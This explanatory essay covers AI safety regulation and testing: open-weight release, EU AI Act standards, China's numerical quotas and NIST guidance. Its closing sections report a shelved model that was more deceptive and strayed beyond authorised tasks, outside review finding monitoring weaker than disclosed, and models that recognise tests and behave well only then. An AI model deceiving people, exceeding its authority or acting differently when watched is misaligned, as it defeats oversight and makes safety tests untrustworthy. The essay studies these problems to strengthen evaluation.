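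Frameworks differ in how they treat open-weight models. The EU code requires safeguards that suit how a company releases its model and that withstand hostile retraining, and it mentions initially withholding the weights as one option. The AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. China's version 3.0 lists the removal of safeguards as a risk of open models. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open release.

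There are good reasons to encourage the open release of model weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights, repeat one another's experiments and work on sensitive subjects without losing their accounts. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use an important technology. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering training data, but withheld the text they had removed.

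The argument for staged release is that a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. The developer can start with vetted users, study what they do and widen access as its safeguards improve, while defenders use the time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic made Claude Mythos available to organisations that secure critical software but not to the general public.

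Whether a developer should publish a model's weights or release the model in stages depends on what it can do without its safeguards. If it adds little to what people can already do with other tools, withholding the weights protects almost nobody and hinders legitimate users. If it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, staged release is much safer, because one mistake would be grave and permanent. A developer can test for this before publication by trying to remove the safeguards itself. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which it retrained for biology and hacking. It released the weights after concluding that even the retrained model fell short of its threshold for High capability.

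## How requirements are tested and compliance is shown

OpenAI set the danger threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Many binding requirements work in much the same way. Legislators write a general term such as "robust", and someone else has to turn it into a test that a model can pass or fail.

### From "robust" to a test result

Suppose the bank wants to show that its loan model meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It gets from the word to a decision in five stages:

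1. The law sets the duty. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and gives no number. It tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to set a pass mark.
2. A technical standard describes how to test. It might require a test on loans from a year that was not in the training data.
3. The provider chooses a metric and a threshold. The bank might decide that the model must be at least 84 per cent accurate on loans from the most recent year. This is the first number in the chain, and the bank has set it.
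4. Testers run the model and record the result. The provider must keep the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, in its technical documentation.
5. Someone decides whether the evidence is good enough. For a loan model, that is the provider, which signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

Most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including lending and recruitment, need only this internal check. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers must go to a notified body if they have not fully applied the official standards. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VII (reproduced by SpringLex), it assesses the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and can run its own tests. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products,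 which often require an outside assessor.

A regulator can still challenge the bank's declaration later and fine the bank up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the regulator would then have to argue about what "appropriate" means for this model.

Even when a threshold is clear, people can disagree about whether a model meets it. If the bank tests 2,000 recent loans and the model gets 84.5 per cent right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 82.9 to 86.1 per cent. The model passes if only the estimate counts, but fails if the lower end of the interval must reach 84 per cent. The bank would need about 20,000 loans to narrow the margin of error to half a percentage point. A standard could specify which rule applies without requiring every lender to use the 84 per cent threshold.

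### The state of the European standards

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply, and public authorities have the burden of proving otherwise.

So far EN 18286, on quality management, has reached that point. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The other standards are at earlier stages:

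| Subject | Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for comment since May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
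| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. The October 2025 draft (CEN, *EN 18286*) has clauses on staff responsibilities, testing, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. A bank that follows the standard therefore gains no presumption that its model is robust. The bank could carry out every procedure correctly and still set the model's accuracy threshold too low.

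Many companies already follow the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission ruled that it could not replace EN 18286. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the Act in its overall aim and in how it defines risk.

The robustness standard has had a slow start. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists an earlier draft that covered accuracy and robustness together, with a comment period that closed in January 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, now shows them as separate projects that both began on 4 August. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to be out for comment by now to be cited before the Act's requirements apply to the bank.

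CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, gives some idea of what a finished robustness standard could contain. It has clauses on designing attacks, on how much the tester should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The attacker's assumed knowledge can determine the test result. For example, a loan applicant who has the bank's formula can calculate how much debt to hide, while one who sees only "approved" or "refused" has to guess.

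A system can also change after its test, and logs help with this problem. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* would require systems to record events automatically, such as changes in the accuracy of predictions. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. An authority could then use the logs to check whether the system in use still behaved like the one in the test report.

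Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether the tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets each provider choose its own metric and threshold is hard to reconcile with the second condition. CEN and CENELEC could satisfy both conditions by requiring providers to record their thresholds, and the reasons for them, before testing. Providers could still choose different thresholds, but they could not lower them after seeing a bad result.

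### Why the EU postponed the requirements

The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The main reason for the postponement was the lack of standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The Commission proposed the postponement a month later. It argued that companies would face higher costs if the duties began before standards and guidance were ready, and that some member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

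The Commission wanted the duties to begin once standards or other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the member states instead made those dates the fixed start. The EU published the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline.

Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duty will apply even if the robustness standard isn't ready. The Commission could fill that gap with common specifications. CMS, a law firm, describes these as binding technical rules that providers must follow unless they show that another solution protects people at least as well. In February the Commission had no plans to write any, though it was considering guidance. Meanwhile, applicants for loans and jobs have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

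### China's numerical quotas

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements. Its national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard grew out of a February 2024 document in which TC260 set quotas for checking training data, so work on it began before TC260 published its general framework.

The standard also sets thresholds for testing the finished service. A provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the service's answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks test whether the service refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a provider from passing by making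 the service refuse almost everything.

These samples are large enough to be informative. A service that gave acceptable answers to only 88 per cent of the questions in the bank would pass a 1,000-question test about 3 per cent of the time. But the provider writes the questions, and a bank of easy ones would produce a high score. The listed risks also include political content such as incitement to subvert state power, so a pass partly measures obedience to censorship rules.

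The letters GB/T mark a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. In practice, this standard has more force because China's binding rules require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and providers can use the standard to see what a satisfactory assessment looks like. It covers only generative AI, so a bank can't use it to decide whether a loan model is acceptable.

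### The voluntary US route

In the US, NIST publishes definitions, test methods and advice, but it does not decide whether a company has followed them. Legislators can give these texts some legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026, for example, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. A court would have to decide what substantial compliance means, and NIST's guidance was not written as a checklist for that purpose.

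Voluntary guidance suits testing methods that are still changing. NIST can publish a draft on measuring uplift, collect criticism and revise it without making any company's product illegal in the meantime. Voluntary guidance gives weaker protection to a rejected loan applicant, who has no contract with NIST and may never learn which tests the bank ran.

### What companies, governments and outside reviewers can see

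A company that tests its own model has the most evidence, including the training data, the weights, early versions and poor test results. But it also chooses the tests and the pass mark, and it loses money if the model fails.

Self-assessment can still stop a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that the tests influenced a costly decision, but weaker evidence that they will influence the next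 one, because no outside body set the standard and OpenAI could lower it.

Government testers don't depend on the model's sales, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. They can also compare models from competing companies, which rarely show one another their unreleased work. But the agreements between developers and NIST's testing centre are voluntary, so a developer can decline or offer limited access. The EU has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

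Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning as well as its model. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), with access to material Anthropic had left out of the public version.

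METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

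The unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have learned this, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers confidential access. However, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and it had no power to delay a release, so someone else would have to act on its findings.

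### Whether industry is deciding questions of rights

Some choices in a technical standard are moral or legal choices. If a standard on bias allowed a gap of ten percentage points between two ethnic groups' loan approval rates, it would in effect set how much unequal treatment a lender may leave in place. Anyone who challenged a lender that met the standard would start at a disadvantage, because the lender would be presumed to comply with the law.

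Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that companies dominate this work. By its count in *Bias Baked In* (2025), 55 per cent of the members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies. It also complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

The Commission replied that industry has the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. According to a questionnaire it cited, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. An association of small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management, and trade unions and consumer groups also take part. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

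Outsiders cannot easily tell which count is right. The Commission holds no official figures on whom the experts represent, and the committee's code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations. A headcount would also not show differences in resources. The consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields, including AI, while a large technology company can pay several specialists to follow a single draft.

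On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Clearing the Commission's conduct does not establish that the standards strike the right balance between lenders and applicants.

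The objection is stronger when a standard sets an acceptable level of harm than when it describes a measurement. Engineers are well placed to decide how many loans a robustness test needs, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap between ethnic groups is tolerable. Legislators or regulators should set that limit in public. In the meantime, existing law offers some protection, since a bank that meets every AI standard can still lose a discrimination case.

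### Models that recognise a test

Any test relies on the system behaving in use as it did when tested. Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. US regulators announced in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

A language model may recognise that it is being tested without anyone having programmed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This makes good test results harder to interpret, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

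Suppose an agent breaks its rules in a share *r* of real tasks, recognises a share *a* of tests, and behaves perfectly in those it recognises. The tests will then show a failure rate of

r × (1 − a)

If an agent breaks its rules in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and follows its rules in those, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. A clean record is also weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. With no failures in 1,000 ordinary tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the agent recognised 900 of those tests, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent.

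Tests of advanced models are still useful, although some critics conclude that they are worthless. If a model misbehaves when it detects signs of a test, testers have no reason to trust it elsewhere. Tests of ability are also less affected than tests of conduct, because a model can deliberately do badly but cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks. The problem barely affects the bank, because a formula with three weights cannot distinguish a test from a real application.

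Testers can also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, using a new model in place of the old one. This works well for chatbots but less well for agents, because a replayed conversation can't reproduce live websites or bank accounts. Researchers with access to a model's weights can suppress the internal patterns linked to suspecting a test and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

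After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added emissions tests on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor systems in use and compare their behavior with the test results. Monitoring can catch a bank's payments agent that begins to exceed its authority, if the bank limits how much the agent can spend before someone notices. It comes too late for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. For such risks, a developer that cannot tell whether a good result is genuine should treat the test as inconclusive and keep stricter safeguards in place.
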